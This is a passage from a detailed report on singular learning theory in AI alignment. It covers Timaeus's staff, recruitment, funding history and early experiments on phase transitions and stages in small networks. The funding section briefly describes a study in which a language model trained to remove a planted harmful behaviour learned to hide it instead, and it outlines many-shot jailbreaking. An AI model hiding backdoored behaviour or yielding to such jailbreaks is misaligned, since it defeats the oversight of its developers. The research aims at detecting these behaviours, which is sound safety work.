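Timaeus then raised its pay quickly. In July 2024 it offered research assistants at least $35 an hour, twice the 2023 rate. In early 2025 it advertised salaries of $70,000 to $140,000 for researchers and engineers. In January 2026 the rate in its *Research Scientist and Research Engineer Roles* was $50 to $100 an hour, and by April it was offering $80,000 to $200,000 a year. None of these job postings required deep knowledge of SLT.

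Some researchers also came to the theory through mentoring. MATS's *Developmental Interpretability* stream asked applicants to spend ten hours on a small open problem and write up their progress. It favoured software developers who could get experiments running quickly. In a later MATS stream, Murfet and Hoogland also sought theorists. They required these applicants to have research experience in a field such as mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, and by default looked for publications as evidence of ability. A theoretical project might be to prove that a sampling method converges, while an empirical one might use SLT's tools to study how a model can unlearn something. Most scholars worked in small teams.

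The theorist's post in the April 2026 call was more demanding. Timaeus wanted someone with a graduate degree, preferably a PhD, who could prove theorems and connect them to experimental predictions. It also valued experience supervising students. AI research assistants already did calculations, ran experiments and wrote code for its staff, and the main bottleneck was now checking and directing that work. A senior mathematician may have more supervisory experience than a young programmer. Timaeus was also starting a fellowship for tenured faculty and other senior researchers who wanted to contribute without leaving their posts.

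### Who came

Eight of the 13 collaborators named in the fuller version of the launch announcement had a connection to the University of Melbourne, where Murfet worked. Susan Wei was a statistician there, five others were PhD students, and Farrugia-Roberts and Liam Carroll had been Murfet's master's students.

Many of the early participants stayed involved. Murfet and all three members of the original core team were among those who co-wrote a position paper on the theory (Hoogland, 2025, *SLT for AI Safety*). Liam Carroll did independent research on a grant, then took a post at Gradient Institute that Timaeus helps to fund (Gradient Institute, *Liam Carroll*). The programme for an October 2026 meeting in Dresden lists Edmund Lau, one of the Melbourne PhD students, at a British government department (MPI CBG, *Singular Learning Theory Days*).

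| Person | Training or field | Earlier alignment work | Later role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Murfet | Algebraic geometry, mathematical logic | None listed | Director of research, Timaeus |
| Jesse Hoogland | MSc in theoretical physics | MATS; assistant in David Krueger's AI safety lab | Executive director, Timaeus |
| Stan van Wingerden | MSc in theoretical physics; technology chief at a trading firm | None listed | Director of engineering, Timaeus |
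| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Mathematics; doctoral student in London | Writing on LessWrong | Strategy and outreach, Timaeus |
| Susan Wei | Statistics | None listed | Co-author of the position paper |
| Shaowei Lin | PhD on SLT | None listed | Announced and spoke at the 2023 summit |
| Simon Pepin Lehalleur | Mathematics; postdoc in Amsterdam | None listed | Co-author of the position paper |
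| Edmund Lau | PhD student in Melbourne | None listed | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Liam Carroll | Master's in mathematics | None listed before his thesis on SLT | Researcher, Gradient Institute |
| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | Master's under Murfet | Assistant in Krueger's lab | Co-author of the position paper |

Most of these people were mathematicians, statisticians and physicists who were new to alignment, so "migration" is a poor word for their careers. Seven of the ten have no listed alignment work before they took up SLT, and none of the biographies lists a job in agent foundations. Gietelink Oldenziel comes closest to an exception, because he was thinking about alignment before he contacted Murfet. Hoogland and Farrugia-Roberts had worked in an AI safety lab. The biographies are short and may leave out earlier work.

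Few, if any, agent foundations researchers appear to have moved to SLT. The new agent foundations team at Resolution, the nonprofit that Timaeus merged into in 2026, consists of Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen describes their work as a continuation of MIRI's.

SLT may still have drawn people who would otherwise have entered agent foundations. Murfet is the best example. He could have started from Kosoy's and Garrabrant's papers but chose a subject closer to the networks companies were building. The number of others who faced the same choice is unknown, but by 2024 MIRI had no agent foundations team for them to join.

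### How many people work on it

Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 10 to 50 full-time researchers work in the area, which is broader than SLT. Judging by titles and authors, about half of the 12 works the entry lists concern SLT, and Murfet or Hoogland wrote or co-wrote five. The works on other topics include studies of how language models learn to reason and how linguistic knowledge emerges during training. The number of full-time SLT researchers in alignment is therefore probably well below 50.

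Timaeus, the SLT group, started with four people, had eight by early 2025, and had about 20 by April 2026. Resolution's agent foundations team has five named members and plans to recruit more. That makes Timaeus about four times as large, but the comparison is rough because its total includes engineers and leaves out academic collaborators, and Resolution's five don't include Kosoy or Altair.

Other people study SLT with no stated interest in alignment. The Dresden meeting brought together specialists in singularity theory, statistics and machine learning, with Watanabe speaking online. Its organisers wanted to introduce more geometers to learning coefficients and decide which problems the field should tackle next, and they did not list alignment among their aims. An increase in SLT papers is therefore weak evidence that more people are working on AI safety.

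### What established alignment researchers thought

The clearest endorsement from agent foundations came from Kosoy, who reviewed developmental interpretability favourably despite the two gaps she found in the theory. Her interest fits her own work, which also uses learning theory to study agents.

There is less evidence of John Wentworth's view of SLT. Wentworth is known for work with David Lorell on natural latents, conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have internal concepts that translate into each other. Murfet told Filan that Wentworth had posted in various places about how SLT relates to the alignment problems he cares about. This indicates interest, but Murfet has a stake in the theory, and his remark is little evidence of whether Wentworth thought theorists should move to it.

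Hubinger gave more practical support. He mentored Hoogland, advised Timaeus and helped lead its first grant. The list of collaborators named at the launch is a weaker sign of approval, since Timaeus noted that being listed did not imply endorsement of its views.

### An invitation to mathematicians

In September 2026 the mathematician Lionel Levine made a broader appeal in *Math for AI Safety*, asking colleagues to take a "civic" stance by choosing problems partly for their benefit to communities beyond mathematics. He arranged the survey by field so that readers could find their own, and posed eight open problems that need no experience in AI safety. SLT appears under analysis and geometry. Logical induction and natural latents appear under other headings, so Levine was recruiting for agent foundations as well.

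One of the problems comes from the older tradition. FairBot is a program that plays a game against another program whose code it can read, and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof they must find, but a real program can search only for so long, so Levine asks how long the proof has to be.

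Another problem concerns the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. When a deep linear network starts from small parameters, its loss can fall in steps, with a long plateau before each drop. Each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The usual definition of the LLC does not work there, because the volume of nearby parameter settings with equal or lower loss does not shrink to zero. Levine asks for a replacement definition and for a proof of whether the new quantity rises from one plateau to the next as the loss falls. As a first experiment that a newcomer could run, he suggests applying the existing LLC estimator along a simulated training run.

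A third problem is whether a low LLC makes a network easier to understand. A small network can learn to add numbers modulo p, as on a clock with p hours. In some exact solutions, each active neuron handles a single frequency, and a researcher can read the algorithm from the weights. Levine asks whether the exact solutions near one of these that have the lowest LLC all share that form. The smallest interesting case has p = 5 and nine hidden neurons. A proof would connect simplicity in SLT's sense to algorithms people can read, while a counterexample would show that a network can be simple in that sense and still hard to interpret.

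Levine thanks Hoogland for conversations, so the survey isn't entirely independent of the SLT group. But he says developmental interpretability has so far rested on relatively small networks and preliminary validation, and that nothing in the theory guarantees that the solution it favours is the one people intended.

For newcomers, he recommends MATS, Resolution and the Iliad Intensive, a month-long course in alignment theory for mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists. AI will help newcomers and may also compete with them. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models wrote about 200 pages of open problems for Levine in a single night. He had an OpenAI model check that the problems were open, well posed and relevant to safety, and started a public collection with those that passed. During the check, the OpenAI model also found a gap in Andrew Critch's published proof about programs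 like FairBot, and Critch corrected it.

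## Who paid for it, and what they expected

The first grants for applying SLT to alignment were small, and most came from people who already knew the applicants. By July 2026 SLT researchers had a share in a grant worth up to $160 million. Their case to funders also changed. In 2023 they asked for money to find out whether the approach worked. A year later they could point to published papers and began proposing ways to use it on existing AI systems.

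### A six-month test

In the summer of 2023, Hoogland, Murfet, Gietelink Oldenziel and van Wingerden applied through Manifund for money to test whether developmental interpretability was viable. Manifund gives experts, called regrantors, a budget to spend on projects they choose. According to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, one regrantor, Rachel Weinberg, offered 10% matching to encourage others, and Evan Hubinger took up the offer. The project had $112,000 at that point. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) puts the eventual total at $143,200, from Weinberg, Hubinger, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd.

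In their Manifund proposal, the applicants expected to have enough evidence within six months to confirm that the programme was viable. They would look for phase transitions in several kinds of network and check whether new internal structure formed at the same time. They measured their output in papers for conferences and journals. They also set aside money for a fellowship to assess, in confidence, whether the work might speed up AI capabilities. They considered this risk low for the first year but were less certain after that. They expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years.

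The applicants set this test and judged the result themselves. They didn't say what would count as failure. In 2024 they announced success, although larger models had not shown the sharp transitions found in small ones. They counted the more gradual stages in the larger models as support for the same theory. Richardson, who worked for Manifund, agreed that they had succeeded, but called his views low-confidence and said he wasn't well placed to judge the research.

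The regrantors had other reasons to give. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland in MATS, which Kidd co-directed. Richardson considered this the ideal use of regranting, because Hubinger knew things about the applicant that an ordinary donor could not. These ties also mean that two of the first four backers were not independent judges. Endorsements by Kosoy and Wentworth made Richardson more confident. Timaeus also listed Wentworth as an endorser in 2024. That listing is better evidence of his opinion than Murfet's remark to Filan, though neither Richardson nor Timaeus quoted him.

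Larger sums followed within months from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, in some rounds, other donors on grants. Each evaluator states how valuable further money would be to each applicant. An algorithm turns those statements into amounts, which the donors can adjust. In the second half of 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $426,000 for Timaeus. Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme with Tallinn as its largest donor, added $29,400. Lightspeed also gave $50,900 for Liam Carroll's work on developmental interpretability, and SFF gave the organisers of the 2023 summit $20,000.

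Hoogland told Richardson he was "pretty sure" that public support on Manifund had played a significant role in winning the SFF money. Manifund (2025) also thought that public comments by Hubinger and Kidd had probably helped. Both have an interest in saying so, and SFF publishes the amounts of its grants but not the reasons for them. Richardson himself thought that Timaeus would probably have found the later money anyway, but that the regrants let it start several months sooner.

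### From papers to near-term uses

Timaeus raised $800,000 between its launch and mid-2024 from Manifund, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and AISTOF (the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund). At that point it could pay its staff until January 2025. These figures come from *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, in which Timaeus asked donors on Manifund for a further $670,000 to cover eight months. More than half of that, $355,000, was for researchers and research assistants, and $55,000 was for computing.

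Timaeus began its funding request with its published papers, but it wanted the money for practical problems in AI safety. One project built on an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a hidden harmful behaviour into a language model. When they trained the model further to remove the behaviour, the model learned to hide it more precisely instead. They suspected that training favours the simplest change that fits the new data. Timaeus proposed to study this with SLT's free energy formula.

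In a related project, Timaeus would look for hidden behaviours by measuring how the LLC changed when the input data changed slightly. It also wanted to study many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of harmful answers until the model produces one itself. The most ambitious project was a safety test of a model's internal structure as well as its behaviour. Timaeus planned to work with Gradient Institute, which shared the cost, to measure how easily further training could undo a model's safety training.

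Donors gave $80,680, about 12% of the request. Adam Gleave, who heads the alignment nonprofit FAR.AI, gave the fullest public assessment. He was impressed by how quickly Timaeus had assembled a strong team and produced research, and he gave it some credit for popularizing the study of networks during training among interpretability researchers. Hoogland later thanked him along with the donors.

But Gleave had not examined the research in depth, and he asked other donors not to defer to him on it. He was sceptical of this kind of theory because he had seen elegant approximations explain little about real networks. His example was the neural tangent kernel, which treats a very wide network as a linear model around its starting parameters. He wanted stronger evidence before accepting SLT. If it proved a dead end, he expected Timaeus to notice and turn to something more valuable.

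Gleave disclosed two small conflicts of interest. He met Timaeus staff about once a month as an informal adviser with no authority over them, and Hoogland worked from a shared office run by FAR.AI, which might earn some rent if Timaeus grew. Austin Chen of Manifund approved the grant and replied that Manifund accepts such conflicts when regrantors declare them.

Gleave was betting on the team more than on the theory. In his August 2026 final report on the grant, Hoogland wrote that Timaeus had not tried to complete all four projects, partly for lack of money and partly because its priorities had changed. That shows some willingness to drop projects. But Timaeus has worked on SLT throughout, so nobody has yet seen whether it would abandon the theory.

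The Survival and Flourishing Fund was more generous than the donors on Manifund. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $343,000 for Timaeus. In January 2025, Timaeus received its largest grants so far. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants, totalling $1,557,000, that Open Philanthropy had recommended. The stated reason was that SLT might explain how training data and architecture determine a model's behaviour on new inputs, which "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". The grants paid for general operations, so Timaeus did not have to deliver a particular project.

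Early in 2025, Timaeus (2025) reported that it had started with $145,000 and now had about $2.5 million for the year. The $2.5 million probably includes much of the Open Philanthropy money. Timaeus said its main concern was still extreme risks from superintelligent systems. It argued that work on current models would test its methods, prepare it for later systems and earn it the credibility to influence their developers. It hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements on leading models within six to twelve months.

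By then Timaeus had a government partner, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models and funds research. They worked on two projects. In one, they studied whether SLT could distinguish a model that had memorised the answers to a test from one that could solve the problems. In the other, they studied how far a model can be compressed, which affects how easily someone could steal it from a company's computers. Hoogland later said that UK AISI, SFF and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had covered the rest of Timaeus's costs. He didn't say how much each had given.

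### What the UK government asked for

UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a call for alignment research, explains why a government would pay for such work. Developers can steer training only through a few choices, such as the data and the learning rate. If researchers could predict when a model was likely to start scheming, a developer could step in before the model did harm and before the company spent the money to train it. Without such a theory, companies are building very capable AI by trial and error.

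The call includes several questions about SLT. UK AISI wants to know which measurements, such as the loss or the LLC, show that a training run has moved from one kind of solution to another. It asks whether the LLC, measured during training, can predict later changes in a model's abilities or honesty. It also asks about susceptibilities, which measure how a part of a model responds to a small change in its training data. Researchers might use them to find what change in the data would produce a given change in behaviour.

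These are open questions, and SLT is one approach among many in the call. UK AISI also asks about the noise in gradient descent, scaling laws, methods for supervising systems more capable than people, and protection against deliberate attacks. Another question, from Kosoy's research in agent foundations, is how to define a formal preference for simple hypotheses under which a computer could plan optimally in a reasonable time. Proofs about learning agents could then apply to real systems instead of idealised ones like AIXI.

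### The grant to Resolution

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving made a much larger grant to Resolution, the nonprofit that Timaeus had merged into. Resolution announced it as $160 million, with a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving was Resolution's only funder at the start, and confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

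Resolution's case for funding covered much more than SLT. Resolution argued that AI systems had become good enough to make real progress on theory and that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, so academics and small nonprofits were working too slowly. The money pays for researchers in several connected areas, AI systems to help with their reasoning, and small and medium-sized experiments. Part of the base funding is for grants to other organisations. Resolution also wanted to look for evidence that alignment is hard, so the grant doesn't depend on a particular theory succeeding.

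Manifund has used the grant to show how much its first regrants achieved. Its donation appeal, *Regranting in 2026* (2026), called the grant Coefficient Giving's largest ever in AI safety and estimated a 53-fold return. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) explains the calculation. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from UK AISI, but Manifund credited Timaeus with only 20% of the grant, or $32 million, and divided that by the $599,700 Timaeus had raised in 2023. By this calculation, the 2023 regrants would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting to date.

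The 20% is a guess, and the calculation counts the conditional $52 million as if Resolution already had it. With only the base, the return is about 36-fold and the regrants would be worth about $5.15 million, slightly less than the $5.2 million. The method also measures good done by money raised. Early donors did pick people who later attracted large funding, but that doesn't show that the research made AI safer.

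The table lists the grants in order. Two rows are totals that overlap with other rows, so the column should not be added up.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | SFF | $20,000 | Organisers of the SLT summit | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 | Six-month test | Richardson |
| Late 2023 | SFF and Lightspeed | $455,400 | General support of Timaeus | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
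| Late 2023 | Lightspeed | $50,900 | Liam Carroll's research | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Mid-2024 | Manifund, SFF, Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF | $800,000 | Total since October 2023 | Timaeus |
| 2024 | Donors on Manifund | $80,680 of $670,000 sought | Near-term safety projects | Timaeus |
| Late 2024 | SFF | $343,000 | General support of Timaeus | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 | Operating expenses | Good Ventures |
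| Early 2025 | Several | About $2.5 million | Total available for 2025 | Timaeus |
| 2025 onwards | UK AISI | Not stated | Research, including work on compressing models | Timaeus |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | All of Resolution's work | Resolution |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supported Timaeus again in 2025, but on different terms. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $276,000, of which Timaeus had already received $70,000. Tallinn pledged the remaining $206,000 as matching funds, at 75 cents for every dollar others gave. To collect all of it, Timaeus had to raise about $275,000 elsewhere by the end of September 2026.

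### What agent foundations received

SFF's records allow a rough comparison with agent foundations, because applicants from both fields went through the same process. The next table includes only recipients whose work clearly belongs to agent foundations. Orthogonal is a small research group in the field, and CORAL is Kosoy's laboratory. AFFINE, a network for agent foundations researchers, received two grants in 2025. James Payor has worked on cooperation between programs like FairBot. The amounts for 2023 include Lightspeed Grants.

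| Round | Timaeus | Agent foundations | Agent foundations recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $455,400 | $1,079,400 | Orthogonal $713,000; Payor $266,000; Jha $100,400 |
| 2024 | $343,000 | $103,000 | Sam Eisenstat $103,000 |
| 2025 | $276,000 | $1,675,000 | Eisenstat $593,000; John Wentworth $258,000; AFFINE $244,000; David Lorell $230,000; Payor $210,000; CORAL $140,000 |

Over the three rounds, agent foundations received about $2.9 million and Timaeus about $1.1 million, including the matching pledge, so SFF did not shift its money from the older field to the newer one. In 2025, the year after MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, agent foundations researchers received about six times as much as Timaeus, and none of it depended on matching donations. They fared much worse in the 2024 round, and SFF's list has no grant for Abram Demski, who was seeking funding that year.

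The totals depend on what counts as agent foundations. The table leaves out the Topos Institute, ALTER and PIBBSS, nonprofits that support some of this research alongside other work. It also leaves out MIRI because, by 2025, MIRI worked mainly on policy and communications. SFF recommended $1.6 million for MIRI that year, and including it would nearly double the 2025 total.

Changes from year to year may also reflect who the evaluators were. SFF's method favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so the amounts don't reflect the evaluators' average opinion of either field. The evaluators named for the main track in 2025 were all different from those named in 2024, and two of them, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, were from MIRI. SFF reports the amounts from each track but not from each evaluator.

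A small grant does not always mean low regard either. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund calculated that with $15 million more to give, it would have recommended another $450,000 for Timaeus, which is more than the original amount.

SFF was only one funder. Open Philanthropy's grants of January 2025 bring Timaeus's total to about $2.6 million, close to the SFF total for agent foundations, whose researchers may have had other donors too. Timaeus was a single organisation that could hire staff and ask a large foundation to cover its operating costs, while most of the agent foundations money went to individuals and very small groups. A young theorist who wanted a salaried job could apply to Timaeus, but to work on agent foundations would mostly have had to apply for a grant.

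Since July 2026 the two fields have also shared a funder, Coefficient Giving, through Resolution. When Resolution announced the grant, it didn't say how much each field would receive.

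## The 2023 research plan and its tests on small networks

In July 2023, at the end of the first SLT summit, Murfet and the three future founders of Timaeus, including Hoogland, published their plan for developmental interpretability. They proposed to watch a network's parts form during training and build an account of the finished network one change at a time, whereas mechanistic interpretability usually starts from the finished network.

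### The plan

Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions to make these transitions the organising principle for interpretability. They did not expect all of it to form that way. Two earlier discoveries had encouraged them. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had found that language models abruptly acquire induction heads, components that detect when a sequence in a text begins to repeat and predict that it will continue as before. Nelson Elhage and colleagues had trained tiny networks whose loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped as their internal arrangement changed.

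The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an adult organism by tracing the key steps in its growth from an embryo. Individual mice differ, but their organs fit together in the same way, and the researchers behind the plan hoped that networks also share internal parts. Hoogland (2024), in *Probing the Developmental Landscape of Neural Networks*, compared an untrained network to a "pluripotent" stem cell and a trained one to a "differentiated" cell. The analogy suggests what to look for, but it is not evidence that networks develop as reliably as embryos do.

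The plan also had a safety purpose. Software engineers who verify programs know that checking inputs and outputs is generally not enough, and the researchers expected the same to be true of AI. An evaluator could at least use a record of transitions to see when a network had changed and which weights to examine. Ideally, developers would catch a dangerous capability or value, such as a tendency to deceive, while it was forming, and could then intervene or stop the training run.

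The authors listed four ways in which the plan could fail:

- Transitions might be too infrequent. A few large structures such as induction heads would form abruptly, and almost everything else would appear gradually.
- They might be too frequent, happening almost constantly somewhere in the network, with no good way to pick out the important ones.
- They might be too large. If each one involved most of the network, researchers would have to reinterpret the whole of it every time.
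- The structures that formed might be too isolated from one another to add up to an understanding of the finished model.

The researchers already had some evidence that transitions would not be too large. Networks can perform very well even when training can only change them along a small number of directions, which suggests that learning is fairly local.

The group's six-month test would begin with Elhage's networks and induction heads, and better tools would come later. In her review, Kosoy said she wasn't convinced that phase transitions should be the central object of study. She would have chosen generalisation instead, because alignment methods have to keep working in new circumstances.

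### Two meanings of "phase transition"

The plan used the term "phase transition" for two kinds of event. In a Bayesian phase transition, which SLT describes, the posterior shifts as the number of examples n grows. A dynamical transition happens within a single training run. The parameters stay for a while near a critical point, where the loss has no slope in any direction, and then move near another. The loss curve is level at first, then drops and levels off again.

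When Timaeus announced its launch in October 2023, a commenter asked whether anyone had established phase transitions outside toy models. Many larger networks have S-shaped loss curves, but the commenter knew of no clear case of a phase transition as physicists use the term. An S-shaped curve can arise simply because a task needs several parts that are useful only together. For example, with the loss (1 − ab)², the slope for each parameter is proportional to the other parameter, so if both start near zero, the loss hardly changes at first, then falls quickly and levels off. The commenter suspected that induction heads form this way.

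A member of the group replied that SLT does connect the two kinds of transition, because critical points of the loss also dominate the posterior. Suppose training moves from one critical point to another with lower loss. If the new point also has a higher LLC, the old point has lower free energy when n is small and the new one does when n is large, so a Bayesian transition exists between them. If the new point has a lower LLC, it has lower free energy at every n, so there is no Bayesian transition. At large n, this second case is the only real obstacle to matching the two kinds of transition. Researchers can therefore estimate the LLC before and after a change and look for a rise.

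The reply's author conceded that Bayesian transitions were not yet established in larger networks, but was reasonably confident that they existed. The commenter accepted that simple S-shaped cases like the one above are dynamical transitions, and asked researchers to specify which meaning of "transition" they intended. The request was fair, because an S-shaped curve is easy to observe but doesn't show that the posterior changes in the way SLT describes.

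### A network with 18 parameters

The first test used Elhage's toy model of superposition, a network trained to compress its inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studied a version with two internal dimensions and six inputs, only one of them active at a time. The network represents each input as an arrow in a plane and has one additional parameter per input, a bias.

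This model is simple enough that Chen and colleagues could prove that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss. In the pentagon, five arrows point to the corners and the network ignores the sixth input. In the hexagon, every input has its own corner. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and an LLC of 8.5. Three parameters, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias, can vary in the pentagon but not in the hexagon, and each adds one half to the hexagon's LLC.

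The free energy formula predicts that the posterior will move from the pentagon to the hexagon at a dataset size of about n = 600. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each of several sizes and saw the change between 600 and 700. They put little weight on the results below 400, where their method of classifying the samples became unreliable. Researchers know the exact LLC of both solutions here, which is rare, so this is one of the cleanest confirmations of SLT in a neural network.

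They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting close to a four-cornered solution so that the runs would pass through several critical points. The loss fell in steps, and its plateaus matched the critical points they had classified. The estimated LLC rose each time the loss dropped. The estimator sometimes gave negative values, which are impossible, but it still ranked the solutions correctly.

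However, the change from pentagon to hexagon, the clearest one in the posterior, never appeared in training. Chen and colleagues thought it might have a low probability of happening at each step. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis says that every dynamical transition has a corresponding Bayesian transition, but that a Bayesian transition may never appear in training. Their calculations supported this for most of the transitions they observed and were inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis is true in general, a developer could not use the free energy formula alone to predict what a training run will do.

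Neubauer and Assis later reproduced these results as an independent project and extended the experiments to inputs that are less sparse.

### Stages in small transformers

*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (2023) predicted that phase transitions would be common in larger networks but "hidden". In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked for such changes in two transformers. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Their attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

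One of the two was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. The other had about 50,000 parameters and did linear regression. Each of its prompts contained pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the next output. Learning a rule from examples in the prompt, without any change to the parameters, is called in-context learning.

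Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. They drew a smooth curve through the estimates and marked a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. These boundaries divided each model's training into five stages.

| Model | End of stage (step) | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
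| Language | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common short sequences and uses token positions |
| Language | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| Language | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| Language | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |
| Regression | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts about zero, whatever the examples |
| Regression | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns the rule from the examples |
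| Regression | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many weights near the output fall to zero |
| Regression | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

In one test, the researchers gave the language model the opening of a Harry Potter novel. After the third and fourth stages, it was better at completing the name "Dursley" once the name had already appeared, which is the kind of completion that induction heads perform.

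The regression model's fourth stage is the best example of a change that barely shows in the loss. The loss fell by only 0.05 over nearly 200,000 steps, while the LLC fell by 44. Over the third and fourth stages, the model also got worse at learning from prompts with unusually large inputs, although it kept improving on typical ones. A safety evaluator would want to know about such a drop in robustness, which the ordinary training curve does not show. Standard measures of the curvature of the loss revealed only one of the four boundaries in this model.

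The number of stages depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much the researchers smooth the curve and how flat it must be to count as a boundary. Almost any uneven curve would yield some stages, so the case for their significance depends on the separate measurements of behaviour and structure, which changed in most of the stages. Repeat runs from five random starting points gave much the same stages, apart from some variation late in the language model's training. The study did not test whether changes in the landscape cause changes in the network, and it concludes only that there is "suggestive evidence" of a link.

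The stages are also not transitions between critical points. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* (2024), a post accompanying the study, acknowledges that the gradients in realistic models never come close to zero and that the loss has no series of plateaus. The LLC is strictly defined only at a minimum, so it is unclear why estimates made during training should be meaningful. The post offers the working hypothesis that the model may be at a critical point for some part of the data.

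The test in the 2023 exchange raises a further difficulty, because the loss and the LLC both fell in three of the ten stages. The main terms of the free energy formula would then favour the later state at every n, so these stages do not look like Bayesian transitions. The smaller terms might still allow them to be, but Hoogland and colleagues called a full theoretical account an open problem. In February 2024, Timaeus nevertheless described the newly found transitions as consistent with phase transitions in the Bayesian sense. That description fits the stages with a rising LLC much better than the others.

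### Single attention heads

An LLC for a whole network can show when something changed but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated LLCs for individual attention heads in the same kind of two-layer language model. While sampling, they varied one head's weights and held the rest fixed. They could also compute the loss on a different set of texts to see how much the head mattered for a particular kind of data.

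The heads' curves looked alike at first but separated during training. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, sorted the heads into the same groups the researchers found by examining what each head does. In the second layer, heads with a low final LLC tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, while those with a high LLC had memorised many common combinations of tokens.

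The two induction heads ended training with almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They tested this by disabling each head in turn. The model's predictions that worsened most without this head involved more punctuation and special characters.

They found a group of heads that worked together in a similar way. Early in training, heads in both layers separately memorised simple token combinations. Later, some first-layer heads lost part of that information and began to support heads in the second layer. One second-layer head that closed brackets became worse at closing nested ones when the researchers cut off information from the first-layer heads. By the end of training, this had little effect on simple pairs.

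These results support the developmental approach more directly than the stages do. To group the heads confidently, Wang and colleagues needed each head's LLC curve over the whole of training, not just its final value. But the LLC only helped identify which heads to examine. To learn what each head did, the researchers still had to disable parts of the network and study its predictions, as in mechanistic interpretability. The comparisons also depend on the LLC estimates being in the right order from lowest to highest.

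### A general method that gives way to memorising

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues tested the trade-off between loss and complexity. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on regression prompts of 16 examples each. Each prompt's hidden rule, a list of eight numbers, was drawn from a fixed set of M rules.

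A network can do this task well in two ways. It can memorise the M rules and work out which best fits the examples in the prompt. This gives the lowest possible loss on the training data but fails on new rules. Alternatively, it can use ridge regression, a statistical method that estimates the rule from the examples alone and works equally well on rules the network has never seen.

Networks trained on up to 128 rules ended close to the memorising solution. Those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between. Surprisingly, networks trained on 16 to 128 rules first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their error on new rules fell and later rose again. Other researchers had already seen this, and Carroll and colleagues wanted to explain it.

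By the free energy formula, the posterior moves from the simpler solution to the more accurate one when

log(n)/n = (difference in loss) / (difference in LLC)

With very few rules, memorising them is both simpler and more accurate than the general method, ridge regression, so there is no reason to learn ridge regression first. With more rules, the memorised list is more complex than ridge regression but still has a lower loss, so ridge regression should come first and memorising later. As the number of rules, M, grows further, ridge regression becomes nearly as accurate as memorising while the list gets still more complex, so the switch to memorising should come later and later.

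In the earlier example of regions A and B, halving the difference in loss and doubling the difference in LLC would delay the change from about n = 4,170 to about n = 19,800.

Carroll and colleagues checked the explanation by estimating the LLCs of the trained networks. As predicted, the LLC of the memorising networks increased with M, and it overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where networks began to learn the general method first. Above 32 rules, it unexpectedly stopped rising, perhaps because the networks had not fully reached the memorising solution.

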